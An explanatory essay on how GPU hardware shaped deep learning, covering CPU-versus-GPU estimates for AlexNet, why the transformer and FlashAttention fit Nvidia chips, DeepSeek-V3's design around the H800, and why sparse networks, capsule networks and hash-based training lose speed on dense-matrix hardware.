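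Lee and his co-authors all worked at Intel, which sold CPUs and, as the blogger mrb points out, had repeatedly delayed its own graphics processor. mrb also objects that the Nvidia card was two years old while the CPU was recent. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, reports that Nvidia's Andy Keane made the same complaint, doubted that Intel had tuned the GPU code properly, and listed ten programs that GPUs had sped up by a factor of 100 or more. Feldman also describes a Georgia Tech study in which one GPU only matched the performance of one or two quad-core CPUs. But Intel helped fund that study, and it used irregular calculations, which suit GPUs less well than dense matrix products do. Lee's team did favour the GPU in one way, by leaving out the time it takes to copy data to and from the card.

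The chips' specifications limit how much Intel's interest could have distorted the result. The GTX 280 had a peak rate of 933 billion FLOPs per second, 9.1 times the i7's 102 billion, and four to five times its memory bandwidth. Under the roofline rule, if both programs are well tuned and move the same data, the GPU's advantage can't exceed the larger of these ratios, about nine. Special circuits can break this limit, as they did in collision detection. Raina's CPU had two cores instead of four, which would raise the limit to about 18 if each core was as fast as the i7's. Raina's team measured a speed-up of up to 72.6 times, so at least a factor of four probably came from an inefficient CPU program.

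Programmers were still finding large gains on CPUs in 2015. *Caffe con Troll* (2015) describes a rebuilt version of Caffe, then the most popular open-source program for convolutional networks. Better batching made the new version 4.5 times as fast as the original on a CPU for CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Without GPUs, researchers would have had a strong reason to find this improvement years earlier, so the fairest comparison between CPUs and GPUs uses tuned programs for both.

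AlexNet's GTX 580 cards were newer than the card Intel tested. *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator*, a post by the research group Epoch AI, lists the GTX 580 at 1.58 TFLOP/s, or 15 times the i7's peak. If the GTX 580 used its arithmetic units as efficiently as the older card did in Intel's test, it would multiply matrices about 6.6 times as fast as the i7. An advantage of 4 to 15 times therefore seems more realistic for AlexNet than 70 times. Tuning AlexNet for a 2012 CPU and timing it could narrow this range.

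### How long the delay might have been

Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys in CPUs doubles every T years. Researchers without GPUs would then have to wait

delay = T × log₂(A)

years to make up for losing an advantage of A, since log₂(A) is the number of doublings needed. If T is two years, an advantage of 2.5 is worth 2.6 years, one of 10 is worth 6.6 years, and one of 70 is worth 12.3 years.

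Two years is a fairly optimistic doubling time. CSET, using the same kind of calculation, equates a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU progress, which implies a doubling every 2.6 years. Hooker says microprocessor performance rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, which implies a doubling every three years, though her figure doesn't account for price. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

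| Doubling time | Advantage of 2.5 | Advantage of 3.9 | Advantage of 10 | Advantage of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 6.6 years | 12.3 years |
| 2.6 years (from CSET) | 3.4 years | 5.1 years | 8.6 years | 15.9 years |
| 3 years (from Hooker) | 4.0 years | 5.9 years | 10.0 years | 18.4 years |

These figures are based on researchers waiting until one CPU can replace one GPU at the same price, but they could buy more CPUs instead. Ten CPUs that lose 20% of their computing power to communication do the work of eight. That would reduce a tenfold GPU advantage to 1.25 and, with a two-year doubling time, shorten the wait from 6.6 years to about eight months. If the GPU advantage were 70-fold, the wait with ten CPUs would still be about six years. In an extreme case of buying more chips instead of better ones, 16 million GTX 580s could in principle have completed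 a training run the size of GPT-4's in three months, according to Epoch AI's simulator. The cards alone would have cost about $5 billion, which nobody would have spent on neural networks in 2012.

CPUs also improved quickly after AlexNet. *Caffe con Troll* gives a rate of 1.3 TFLOP/s for a single Intel Haswell chip in 2015, more than 80% of the GTX 580's peak. But a CPU with enough cores to reach that rate cost far more than a gaming card, which sold for about $300. Custom chips could also have shortened the wait. If a company had begun designing one in 2012, it would have been ready around 2015, given the two to three years of development that Hooker cites. The longest delays in the table could only have happened if companies had seen that neural networks were useful and then done nothing to speed them up.

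Slower experiments would have lengthened the delay. Going by peak speeds, one i7 CPU would have needed five to six months to train AlexNet, which took five to six days on two GPUs. A team training two networks a year instead of one a week would have taken much longer to learn which designs work. Without a result like AlexNet, the field would also have drawn fewer students and less funding, which would have slowed the next result.

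With a two-year doubling time, a 4- to 15-fold GPU advantage implies a delay of about four to eight years. This is a reasonable starting estimate, but the true delay could be longer. Clusters and custom chips would have shortened it, but lost momentum could have lengthened it by more, and nobody can measure that effect.

### Did the wrong hardware cost decades?

Hooker makes the larger claim that the long wait for success after 1989, in the years before GPUs, was "in large part due to incompatible hardware". The best evidence is that in essays from the 1980s, which Hooker cites, Geoffrey Hinton and others were already arguing that neural networks needed massive parallelism.

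In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (2019), Google's Jeff Dean writes that computers became powerful enough to train large networks on realistic problems only in the late 2000s, after two more decades of Moore's law. In his account, the earlier computers were too slow, while in Hooker's they were the wrong kind. Slow computers hold back every method that needs a lot of computation, but a hardware lottery requires machines that hold back one idea more than its rivals.

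The delay formula gives a rough idea of how much of the wait each explanation can account for. At one doubling every two years, the 23 years from 1989 to 2012 brought about 11.5 doublings, or a gain of roughly 2,900 times. A GPU advantage of 4 to 15 times equals two to four doublings, and an advantage of 70 times equals about six. If a similar parallel chip had been available all along, it would have brought AlexNet's level of computing power forward by four to twelve years. The rest of the wait was for faster chips of any kind. This estimate may understate Hooker's case, because parallel hardware could have had a bigger advantage over the CPUs of 1989, which lacked the vector units that give the i7 a fourfold gain in peak speed.

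To succeed earlier, deep learning would have needed data as well as computing power. Tim Hwang argues in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that a lack of computing power would have held neural networks back even if the data had been available sooner. Understanding AI makes the converse point that LeCun wouldn't have had enough images in the early 1990s even with a big enough supercomputer. Both can be right, and Hooker herself invokes the "Anna Karenina principle", that lacking any one necessary condition is enough to cause failure.

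Sara Hooker's claim that hardware delayed deep learning by decades is weaker for the 1990s, because a neural network trained on a GPU in 1995 would have had no ImageNet to learn from. By 2012 ImageNet was available, so a lack of GPUs could have delayed deep learning then. Fei-Fei Li attributes AlexNet to the combination of neural networks, big data and GPU computing. Her account supports giving data as much credit as GPUs, but it can't show which would have been harder to replace.

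### Would the networks have taken the same form?

One objection to Hooker is that the fit between neural networks and GPUs was not a matter of luck. Deep networks and brains are both large, fairly uniform networks that learn by prediction, and they often come to represent what they see in similar ways. On this view, general principles of intelligence explain the similarities, while hardware explains the differences. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull and learns from one experience at a time, so it relies on sparse connections and slow signals. A GPU can draw far more power but needs dense operations, so its networks use large matrices and big batches. If this view is right, any hardware that fits the principles closely enough should be able to support some kind of successful network.

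If this is right, neural networks would probably have won without GPUs. But it also implies that different hardware would have led to different networks, so much of Hooker's point about form would still hold. The evidence from brains is also weaker than it may seem, because brains inspired artificial neural networks and some resemblance was to be expected.

Intel's measurements suggest that CPUs alone would have pushed researchers toward dense matrices much as GPUs did, at least at first. The i7 did 94 billion FLOPs per second on dense matrix products and 4.9 billion when it multiplied sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, by single vectors. The dense rate was 19 times the sparse rate on the i7 and 40 times on the GTX 280, so the GPU only about doubled the ratio. Part of each gap comes from multiplying by only one vector, not from the zeros.

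The two chips also had similar ridge points, about 3 FLOPs per byte for the i7 and 7 for the GTX 280, compared with 295 for an H100. Researchers with only CPUs would still have had good reason to use dense matrices and large batches. *Caffe con Troll*, for example, got its speed-up on CPUs from batching.

GPUs may have changed which kinds of neural network became popular. Google's CPU network used sparse connections, and Coates's team had to regroup connections like these into dense blocks for GPUs. If large CPU clusters had remained the usual way to train networks, this sparser design might have stayed popular, and companies might have built their first custom chips to suit it. Those chips would then have influenced which networks researchers tried next. Researchers can't test this by running a single network on several kinds of machine, because they would also have to recreate a decade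 of investment in a different chip.

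## Why does the transformer suit the GPU, and how have the two shaped each other?

The transformer is the design behind nearly all large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for machine translation, which recurrent networks then dominated. One aim was to let the network train in parallel, so its fit with the GPU was partly deliberate. Programmers have since rewritten its central operation, attention, for each new generation of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia has added features that speed it up.

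### Step by step or all at once

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time. It stores what it has read in a list of numbers, the hidden state, and computes each new state from the previous one and the next token. It can't start on state 500 before finishing state 499, even in training, when the whole text is available from the beginning. A GPU can process several texts side by side, but memory limits how many. With 32 texts, each step multiplies the recurrent weights by only 32 hidden states. Unless the program can keep the weights on the chip between steps, that gives about 32 FLOPs per byte, a ninth of what an H100 needs to be compute-bound under the roofline rule.

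A transformer has no hidden state to pass along. It uses matrix products to compute three lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies each query by the keys of all the tokens, which gives a table of scores for how relevant each token is to each other one. A function called softmax turns every row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the row's total. The output for a token is the average of all the values, using these weights:

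attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token, and d is the length of a query. In training, a mask hides the later tokens from each position, so a language model can predict every token of a text in a single pass. With 32 texts of 512 tokens, each weight matrix multiplies 16,384 lists of numbers at once, instead of the 32 it would multiply if the model processed one position of each text at a time.

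Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer by the number of operations they need and by how many of these must happen one after another. For n tokens, each represented by d numbers, and with the 512 numbers per token of their smaller model:

| Layer | Operations (order of magnitude) | 50 tokens | 4,096 tokens | Sequential steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²d | 1.3 million | 8.6 billion | constant |
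| Recurrent | nd² | 13.1 million | 1.1 billion | n |

For a sentence of 50 tokens, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer. For 4,096 tokens it needs eight times as many, but its number of sequential steps stays constant, while the recurrent layer takes 4,096 steps. These counts leave out constant factors and the products that create the queries, keys and values. Those products take on the order of nd² operations, which reduces attention's advantage on short sentences.

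Speed also influenced the formula for the scores. An older method, additive attention, scores each pair of tokens with a small neural network. In theory it needs a similar amount of computation, but Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products because they can use highly optimized matrix-multiplication code, which makes them faster in practice. Additive attention worked better than plain dot products when d was large, so the team divided the dot products by √d to correct this.

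### How FlashAttention avoids the memory bottleneck

Attention was still a poor match for the GPU's memory. A standard program computes the table of scores, writes it to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights and reads them again to average the values. For N tokens, each table has N² entries. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, N is 1,024 and d is 64, so the product QKᵀ performs about 57 FLOPs per byte. That is well below the 153 an A100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even this matrix product is memory-bound, because it turns two narrow matrices into a large square one that the chip has to write out. The softmax does far less arithmetic per byte.

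Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, got around this with a single kernel that never stores the full table. Each multiprocessor of an A100 has 192 KB of on-chip memory. By the team's estimate, this memory is about ten times as fast as main memory. The kernel works on pieces that fit into it:

1. Load a block of keys and values onto the chip.
2. Load a block of queries and compute the scores for this pair of blocks only.
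3. Use the scores to update a running result for each query, then discard them.
4. Repeat until every block of queries has met every block of keys.

The difficulty is that softmax divides by a total over the whole row, which the kernel doesn't know until it has seen every block. It therefore keeps three things for each query: the highest score so far (m), the total of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and an unfinished output (O). Programs subtract the highest score before taking exponentials to keep the numbers from overflowing, so a new highest score means rescaling the old results. In the form that later versions use, a block with scores s and values v changes them to

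m′ = max(m, highest s)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

O′ = e^(m − m′) O + Σ e^(s − m′) v

and after the last block the kernel divides O by ℓ. Suppose the first block has scores of 2 and 4. Then m is 4 and ℓ is e⁻² + 1, or 1.135. If the second block has scores of 5 and 1, m rises to 5. The old total shrinks to 1.135 × e⁻¹ = 0.418, the new block adds 1 + e⁻⁴ = 1.018, and ℓ becomes 1.436. Computing all four exponentials together gives the same total, so the method is exact.

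Training also needs the attention weights in the backward pass. The kernel recomputes them from the blocks instead of storing them, which takes extra arithmetic. On an A100 running the attention of a medium-sized GPT-2, FlashAttention performed 13% more FLOPs than the standard program but moved 4.4 GB to and from main memory instead of 40.3 GB. The time for a forward and backward pass fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. At the A100's bandwidth of 1.5 to 2 TB/s, moving 40.3 GB takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, roughly half to two-thirds of the original time.

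Whole models sped up less, because attention is only part of their computation. Dao and colleagues report that GPT-2 trained three times as fast as with the usual software, and that BERT, a Google language model with shorter inputs, trained 15% faster than the record at the time. Memory use now grew in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of its length, which made longer texts practical.

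FlashAttention also made the transformer's competitors less attractive. Researchers had proposed many approximate forms of attention that needed far fewer FLOPs on long texts, but many of these ran no faster in practice, and few people adopted them. Some were faster than FlashAttention beyond about 1,000 tokens, but because FlashAttention was exact and well tuned, approximating attention now gained less speed. FlashAttention can't explain the transformer's original success, since the transformer had already spread widely by 2022, but it made the design harder to displace.

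### When exponentials became the bottleneck

FlashAttention-2 spread the work over more of the chip. FlashAttention-3 adapted the kernel to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) rewrote it for the next generation, Blackwell, and found that the bottleneck had moved. Each multiprocessor on Blackwell's B200 performs 8,192 Tensor Core FLOPs per clock cycle, twice as many as on an H100, but still computes only 16 exponentials.

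For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with d = 128, the two matrix products take 4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles. The tile's 128² exponentials, at 16 per cycle, also take 1,024 cycles. On an H100 the matrix products would take 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could finish in half that time while the Tensor Cores were busy. The backward pass has a different bottleneck, the fast memory inside each multiprocessor, where traffic takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the matrix products.

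FlashAttention-4 computes some of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units. It rewrites each as a power of two and splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. It handles the whole number by changing a few bits of the stored result and approximates the rest with a short polynomial. This adds an error of at most 0.009%, far below the 0.39% that rounding to BF16 can cause. Because the method uses up the chip's fastest storage, the kernel applies it to only 10 to 25% of the entries. The kernel also skips the rescaling step unless the highest score has risen enough to change the results by a factor of more than 256. A final division corrects for the skipped steps.

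The new kernel reaches 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. According to a post by the team, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, Nvidia has since built many of the same techniques into cuDNN, which now performs about as well. In September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah gained a further 7.3% on average, partly by replacing the running maximum with a fixed number where they could (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*).

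### Chip features that help transformers

Nvidia has also changed its chips in ways that help transformers. Hopper's Tensor Cores handle FP8, an 8-bit number format, and Nvidia calls its software for training with FP8 the Transformer Engine. Blackwell added FP4, a 4-bit format. Despite the Transformer Engine's name, these formats speed up any network that relies on matrix products.

Faster exponentials are a more specific change, since attention needs one for every pair of tokens, while a typical image classifier needs only a few at its output. According to Zadouri and colleagues, the B300 and GB300 compute 32 exponentials per cycle, twice the B200's rate. The exponentials for the same tile would take 512 cycles, half as long as the matrix products, which is the same ratio as on the H100. Zadouri and colleagues don't say why Nvidia made the change, but the faster rate removes the bottleneck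 they had described.

FP4 brings the problem back, because it speeds up the matrix products but not the softmax between them. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes a kernel whose forward pass runs up to 2.13 times as fast as the BF16 version. Reaching that speed required changing how the kernel produces the softmax weights, as well as using the shorter format.

Each adjustment fits the transformer and the GPU a little more closely to each other. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) cites FlashAttention and the TPU's support for BF16 as examples of hardware and machine-learning software evolving together. He also warns that a chip designed for the transformers of 2020 could soon be out of date if later models use a different form of attention. If attention stopped using softmax, faster exponentials would lose much of their value, though fast matrix products would probably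 still be useful.

### A model built around the limits of its chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek designed its V3 model around the H800, a variant of the H100 GPU that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same generation of Tensor Cores as the H100, but Nvidia cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in one server, from 900 to 400 GB/s.

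V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The experts are on different GPUs, so tokens have to be sent between GPUs. In the setup Zhao's team describes, which has eight servers of eight GPUs each, NVLink carries about 160 GB/s in practice and the InfiniBand links between servers carry about 40 GB/s. If a token's eight experts were on eight servers, it would have to be sent over InfiniBand eight times.

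DeepSeek therefore restricted the router to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then passes it on to the right GPUs, which halves the worst-case traffic between servers. The limit sometimes excludes an expert the router would otherwise have picked, so the wiring determined part of the network's structure, as the connections between AlexNet's two cards did.

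The team also trained V3 largely in FP8. In tests on two smaller models, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% relative to BF16. But Hopper's Tensor Cores keep only 13 fractional bits when they add up FP8 products, too few for stable training of large models. DeepSeek's method also needed a separate scaling factor for each small group of numbers, which meant moving partial results to the ordinary cores. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers for more precise addition and for scaling inside the Tensor Cores. They note that Blackwell already supports a form of this scaling.

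One of DeepSeek's experiments is a small but well-documented case of the hardware lottery. The team invented LogFMT, a number format that stores logarithms, and used it to compress the data that GPUs send each other. In tests on models with about seven billion weights, LogFMT gave better training accuracy than FP8 with the same eight bits. But the GPU computed logarithms and exponentials too slowly, and converting the numbers would have added 50 to 100% overhead to communication, so DeepSeek dropped the idea.

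V3 also had to deal with the transformer's weakness in generating text. The model has to produce one token before it can start on the next, so it loses the parallelism of training. At every step it rereads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, mostly to multiply a matrix by a single vector, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. V3 compresses these keys and values to 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B. A recurrent network would instead read only a hidden state of fixed size. The transformer therefore suits the GPU mainly in training and in reading long inputs.

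### Did the transformer win on merit or on fit?

Parallel training can't be the whole reason for the transformer's success, because convolutional translation models already had it. One such model, ConvS2S, scored 25.16 on an English-German test that compares translations with human ones. The smaller transformer of Vaswani and colleagues scored 27.3 with about a third of the reported training compute, while GNMT, Google's recurrent system, scored 24.6 with about seven times the transformer's. The transformer paper gives compute in FLOPs, but its figures look like converted training times. The smaller transformer trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, and at 9.5 TFLOP/s each, close to the chip's peak, that comes to the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs listed. The figures therefore mix how well a network learns with how well it uses the chip.

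Later comparisons mostly used the LSTM (long short-term memory), the most common recurrent network. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compares models with equal numbers of weights, trained on the same data. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a text as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This difference has nothing to do with speed. It fits the earlier point by Vaswani's team that a recurrent network has to retain information from a distant token through every step in between, while attention connects any two tokens directly.

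Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the FLOPs that LSTMs and modern transformers needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many for a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as many for a stricter target, so the transformer's lead grew with scale. But the largest models had fewer than 30 million weights, and the LSTMs had a single layer, which had worked better than two in the team's tests. Better settings might also narrow the gap, because the team found little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to tune transformers.

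Equal FLOPs and equal training time can give different answers because

training time = FLOPs / (peak rate × share of the peak that the program reaches)

and the last term depends on how well the network suits the chip. Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *The Languini Kitchen*, measured both on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming card. A standard LSTM processed 1,464 tokens per second in training. A transformer of the GPT type and similar size managed about 55,000, or 38 times as many, going by the number of tokens it trained on. Part of this gap is due to the LSTM program, a simple loop that specialists could have sped up.

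The team considered the LSTM too slow to test at scale and built a "quasi-LSTM" instead. They removed the weights that link each state to the previous one, so that only a simple multiplication and addition remained sequential, and processed 16 tokens at a time. This raised the speed to 11,143 tokens per second. They then trained both kinds of model for fixed numbers of hours and measured their perplexity (lower means better predictions) on books held back from training.

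| Model | Training time | Total FLOPs | Average speed | Normalised perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 hours | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 36 TFLOP/s | 2.197 |
| Transformer | 24 hours | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 36 TFLOP/s | 2.146 |
| Transformer | 96 hours | 11.9 × 10¹⁸ | 34 TFLOP/s | 2.032 |
| Quasi-LSTM | 96 hours | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7 TFLOP/s | 2.215 |

After 96 hours the transformer was ahead by 0.18, but it had also performed five times as many FLOPs. Judging by the 12-hour and 24-hour runs, a transformer given the quasi-LSTM's 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs would score about 2.16, and its lead would shrink to about 0.05. Most of the gap at equal time therefore came from the transformer's greater speed on the chip. Stanić and colleagues write that the quasi-LSTM beats the transformer beyond about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, but their measurements don't show this, since the transformer did better with 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs than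 the quasi-LSTM did with 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The quasi-LSTM did improve faster with more training, and by extending both trends the team expects it to catch up at equal time after roughly 50,000 hours, about 500 times longer than their longest run.

Gundlach's team found a much larger gap, perhaps partly because the two teams compared different models. Stanić's team replaced only the attention step and kept the rest of the transformer, while Gundlach's team used a traditional LSTM throughout. Some of the transformer's advantage may therefore come from the layers around attention, which a recurrent network can also use.

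The transformer probably had two advantages over the traditional LSTM. It learned more per FLOP, especially from long texts, and a GPU could perform many more of its FLOPs per second. The two are hard to separate completely, because the transformer's lead per FLOP grew with the amount of computation, and GPUs made that much computation practical. On slower machines, researchers might have seen a much smaller difference and had less reason to switch.

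The traditional LSTM lost out to the transformer, but that is weak evidence against recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network, using models with up to seven billion weights and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs. It reports that the xLSTM performs competitively, with compute that grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

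## Which neural network ideas lose speed on hardware built for dense matrix multiplication?

An idea can reduce the arithmetic in a neural network and still make it slower. Suppose that 90% of a layer's weights are zero, so it needs only a tenth of the multiplications. If the kernel that skips the zeros runs at 5% of the chip's peak rate and the dense kernel runs at 70%, then

sparse time / dense time = 0.10 × (70 / 5) = 1.4

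and skipping the zeros takes 1.4 times as long as multiplying by them. With these two rates, the sparse kernel wins only if more than about 93% of the weights are zero. Slowness like this has held back some ideas. Designers rescued others by rewriting them as dense matrix products, and a few ideas also had problems with accuracy that no chip would have fixed.

### Networks with most of their weights removed

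Pruning a network means setting its less important weights to zero. If the zeros can fall anywhere, the sparsity is unstructured. A kernel then has to store the position of every remaining weight and fetch the matching inputs from scattered places in memory. It also can't pass the weights directly to the Tensor Cores, which operate on full blocks.

*Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (Gale, Zaharia and colleagues, 2020) describes kernels for sparse neural networks on Nvidia's V100, the best of which reached 27% of the chip's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic. For one LSTM layer, the sparse kernel was faster than the dense one once at least 71% of the weights were zero. Nvidia's own sparse library was faster only once about 98% were zero. Engineers had designed such libraries for scientific problems, where often more than 99% of the matrix entries are zero.

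Those 32-bit figures overstate the sparse kernel's relative speed, because the V100's Tensor Cores work only in 16-bit formats. With 16-bit data, Gale's fastest kernel ran at 5.57 TFLOP/s, or 4.5% of the Tensor Cores' peak of 125 TFLOP/s. The 5% in the example above is therefore realistic. If a dense kernel ran at 70% of that peak, the sparse kernel would need a matrix with about 94% zeros to finish in the same time.

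Large language models don't tolerate that many zeros. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the perplexity (lower is better) of two of Meta's Llama models after pruning. The table gives its figures for RIA, the better of two pruning methods on these models.

| Model | No pruning | 50% zeros, anywhere | 50% zeros, 2:4 pattern | 70% zeros, anywhere |
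|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 5.47 | 6.88 | 11.3 | 68.8 |
| Llama 13B | 4.88 | 5.95 | 8.44 | 52.0 |

Nvidia partly accommodated sparsity with the 2:4 pattern, introduced with the A100 generation in 2020. At least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. The program stores the other two, each with a two-bit label for its position in the group. The Tensor Cores use the labels to pick the matching inputs, which nearly doubles their rate. Every group takes the same space and time, so the chip avoids the irregular work that slows other sparse kernels. The peak speed Nvidia advertises for the H100 requires this pattern.

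But the important weights often don't fall two to a group. If half the weights in a matrix are zero at random, 5 in 16 groups of four have three or four non-zero weights, and about 19% of the non-zero weights don't fit the pattern. Lu and colleagues found a similar share, 17.7%, in practice. Forcing a model into the pattern deletes some important weights and keeps some unimportant ones, which is why perplexity rises so much more in the 2:4 column.

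The table also suggests that hardware isn't the main obstacle to this kind of pruning. Llama 13B with half its weights removed has about as many weights left as Llama 7B, but its perplexity is 5.95, against 5.47 for the 7B model. Even on a chip that skipped every zero with no overhead, a user would get better predictions from the 7B model with about the same computation. RIA prunes a finished model, though, and a network that learns to be sparse during training may lose less accuracy. Gale's team, working with smaller models, got sparse networks that ran 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as dense ones with the same accuracy.

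### When skipping zeros saves time

Sparsity is more useful when memory limits the speed, as it does when a language model generates text for a few users. A compressed matrix loads faster, which can save time even if the arithmetic is inefficient. Lu and colleagues say their kernel is the first to beat cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for dense matrices, at around 50% zeros on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. They tested it on an H100 with batches of 16 and 32.

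One kernel puts as many weights as possible into the 2:4 pattern and moves most of the surplus into empty slots elsewhere. The ordinary cores handle the rest, typically less than 1%. When the model reads a long prompt and arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck, the kernel is slower than cuBLAS.

*Celty* (2026) describes a kernel that also skips zeros in the inputs and processes one token at a time. With 30% zeros, the kernel was about 1.2 times slower than cuBLAS on smaller layers, but with 50% zeros it was 1.49 times as fast on average.

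Grouping the zeros into blocks helps too, because each remaining block is a small dense matrix. Xia, Lion and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models*, split each weight matrix into a block-sparse part and a product of two thin dense matrices. They trained the model with this structure because imposing a pattern after training could sharply reduce its quality. They tested a layer with 95% of its blocks set to zero on a Quadro RTX 6000, an older Nvidia GPU. Including the thin matrices, it needed about a quarter of the dense layer's multiplications, but it ran only 1.49 times as fast with 16 × 16 blocks and 2.33 times as fast with 64 × 64 blocks. With PyTorch's block-sparse routine, it was slower than the dense layer at every block size.

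| Test | Multiplications left | Speed relative to dense |
|---|---|---|
| Gale and colleagues, 71% zeros, 32-bit | 29% | about the same |
| Xia and colleagues, 16 × 16 blocks | about 25% | 1.49 times |
| Xia and colleagues, 64 × 64 blocks | about 25% | 2.33 times |
| Celty, 50% zeros in weights and inputs | about 25% | 1.49 times |
| Celty, 70% zeros in weights and inputs | about 9% | 2.19 times |

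(The shares for Celty assume that zeros in the weights and inputs fall independently.)

Hooker predicted a fix for the lost speed of unstructured pruning. Six years later, that fix exists only for some memory-bound jobs that use kernels specialists wrote by hand.

### Capsule networks

Capsule networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that runs poorly on modern chips. A capsule is a group of units that output a vector, a short list of numbers describing part of an image. It multiplies its vector by small matrices to predict the vectors of the capsules in the next layer. A procedure called routing compares these predictions, gives more weight to those that agree, and repeats this several times.

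Routing creates a lot of memory traffic. In the original network, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton published in 2017, each of 1,152 capsules sends a vote of 16 numbers to each of ten others. That makes 184,320 numbers per image, or about 74 MB for a batch of 100 images in 32-bit format, far more than a GPU of the time could keep on the chip. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) reports that, during routing on an Nvidia P100, the arithmetic units were busy 38.6% of the time on average, while the units that load and store data were busy 85.9% of the time.

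*CapsAcc* (2018) instead identifies squashing, a step that rescales each vector, as the bottleneck and concludes that arithmetic limits capsule networks more than memory does. But it infers this from how long each step took, and a step can be slow because it is waiting for data. The P100 measurements are more direct, although the two projects may also have used quite different programs. Computing the votes is another problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) point out that a capsule convolution amounts to many small matrix products, while an ordinary convolution is one large product. They rewrote the capsule convolution with CUDA and made it about four times as fast.

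Software is also part of the problem. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Google researchers Barham and Isard (2019) argue that accelerators encourage compilers to rely on a few large, heavily tuned kernels, which makes unusual research harder. On a GPU or TPU, their capsule operations needed either a new kernel or a combination of existing ones.

Barham and Isard tried compilers that search automatically for a fast kernel. Even for an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, the result was eight times too slow after an hour's search. In another test, a search of about 17 minutes found a kernel that beat a hand-tuned CUDA version, but a full model may need many kernels, and researchers have to search again whenever they change the design. The easiest and fastest solution was to build the capsules from operations already in PyTorch and TensorFlow, which meant copying and rearranging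 about a hundred times more data than necessary.

*Learning to compute inner consensus* (2019) reports a similar problem. Its convolutional capsule networks needed fewer FLOPs and weights than comparable ordinary networks, but they were much slower and ran out of memory while still fairly small. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, attributes these problems to the voting step as well as routing and calls for more flexible tools.

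Capsule networks clearly lost speed for reasons unrelated to how well they learn, but they might still have failed on other chips. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* that the original 2017 design most likely can't work beyond toy examples. It was meant to break an object into a hierarchy of parts, called a parse tree, but they found no such hierarchy in the trained networks. A faster chip would not have supplied one. Their argument covers only that design, however, and slow experiments may have kept researchers from finding a better one.

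### Training with hash tables on a CPU

In 2019 Beidi Chen and colleagues at Rice University introduced SLIDE, a program designed to exploit sparsity on CPUs. The idea is that only a few units in a large layer respond strongly to any one input, so the program should find those units and ignore the rest.

SLIDE computes only some of a network's units for each input, and chooses them with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar lists of numbers the same label. The program labels each unit according to its weights and stores the units in tables by label. It then labels each input in the same way, and computes and updates only the units with a matching label. Most of this work is looking up data in scattered parts of memory, which suits a CPU's large caches and independent cores better than it suits a GPU.

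The team reported that SLIDE on a 44-core CPU trained a network 3.5 times as fast as standard dense training on a V100. A later version, developed with Intel, was up to seven times as fast. But the task suited SLIDE unusually well. The network recommended products from a catalogue of hundreds of thousands, with one output unit per product, and almost all of the products were irrelevant to any given customer. Most neural networks have nothing this sparse. The 44-core machine was also expensive, so the cost of training did not fall as much as the training time.

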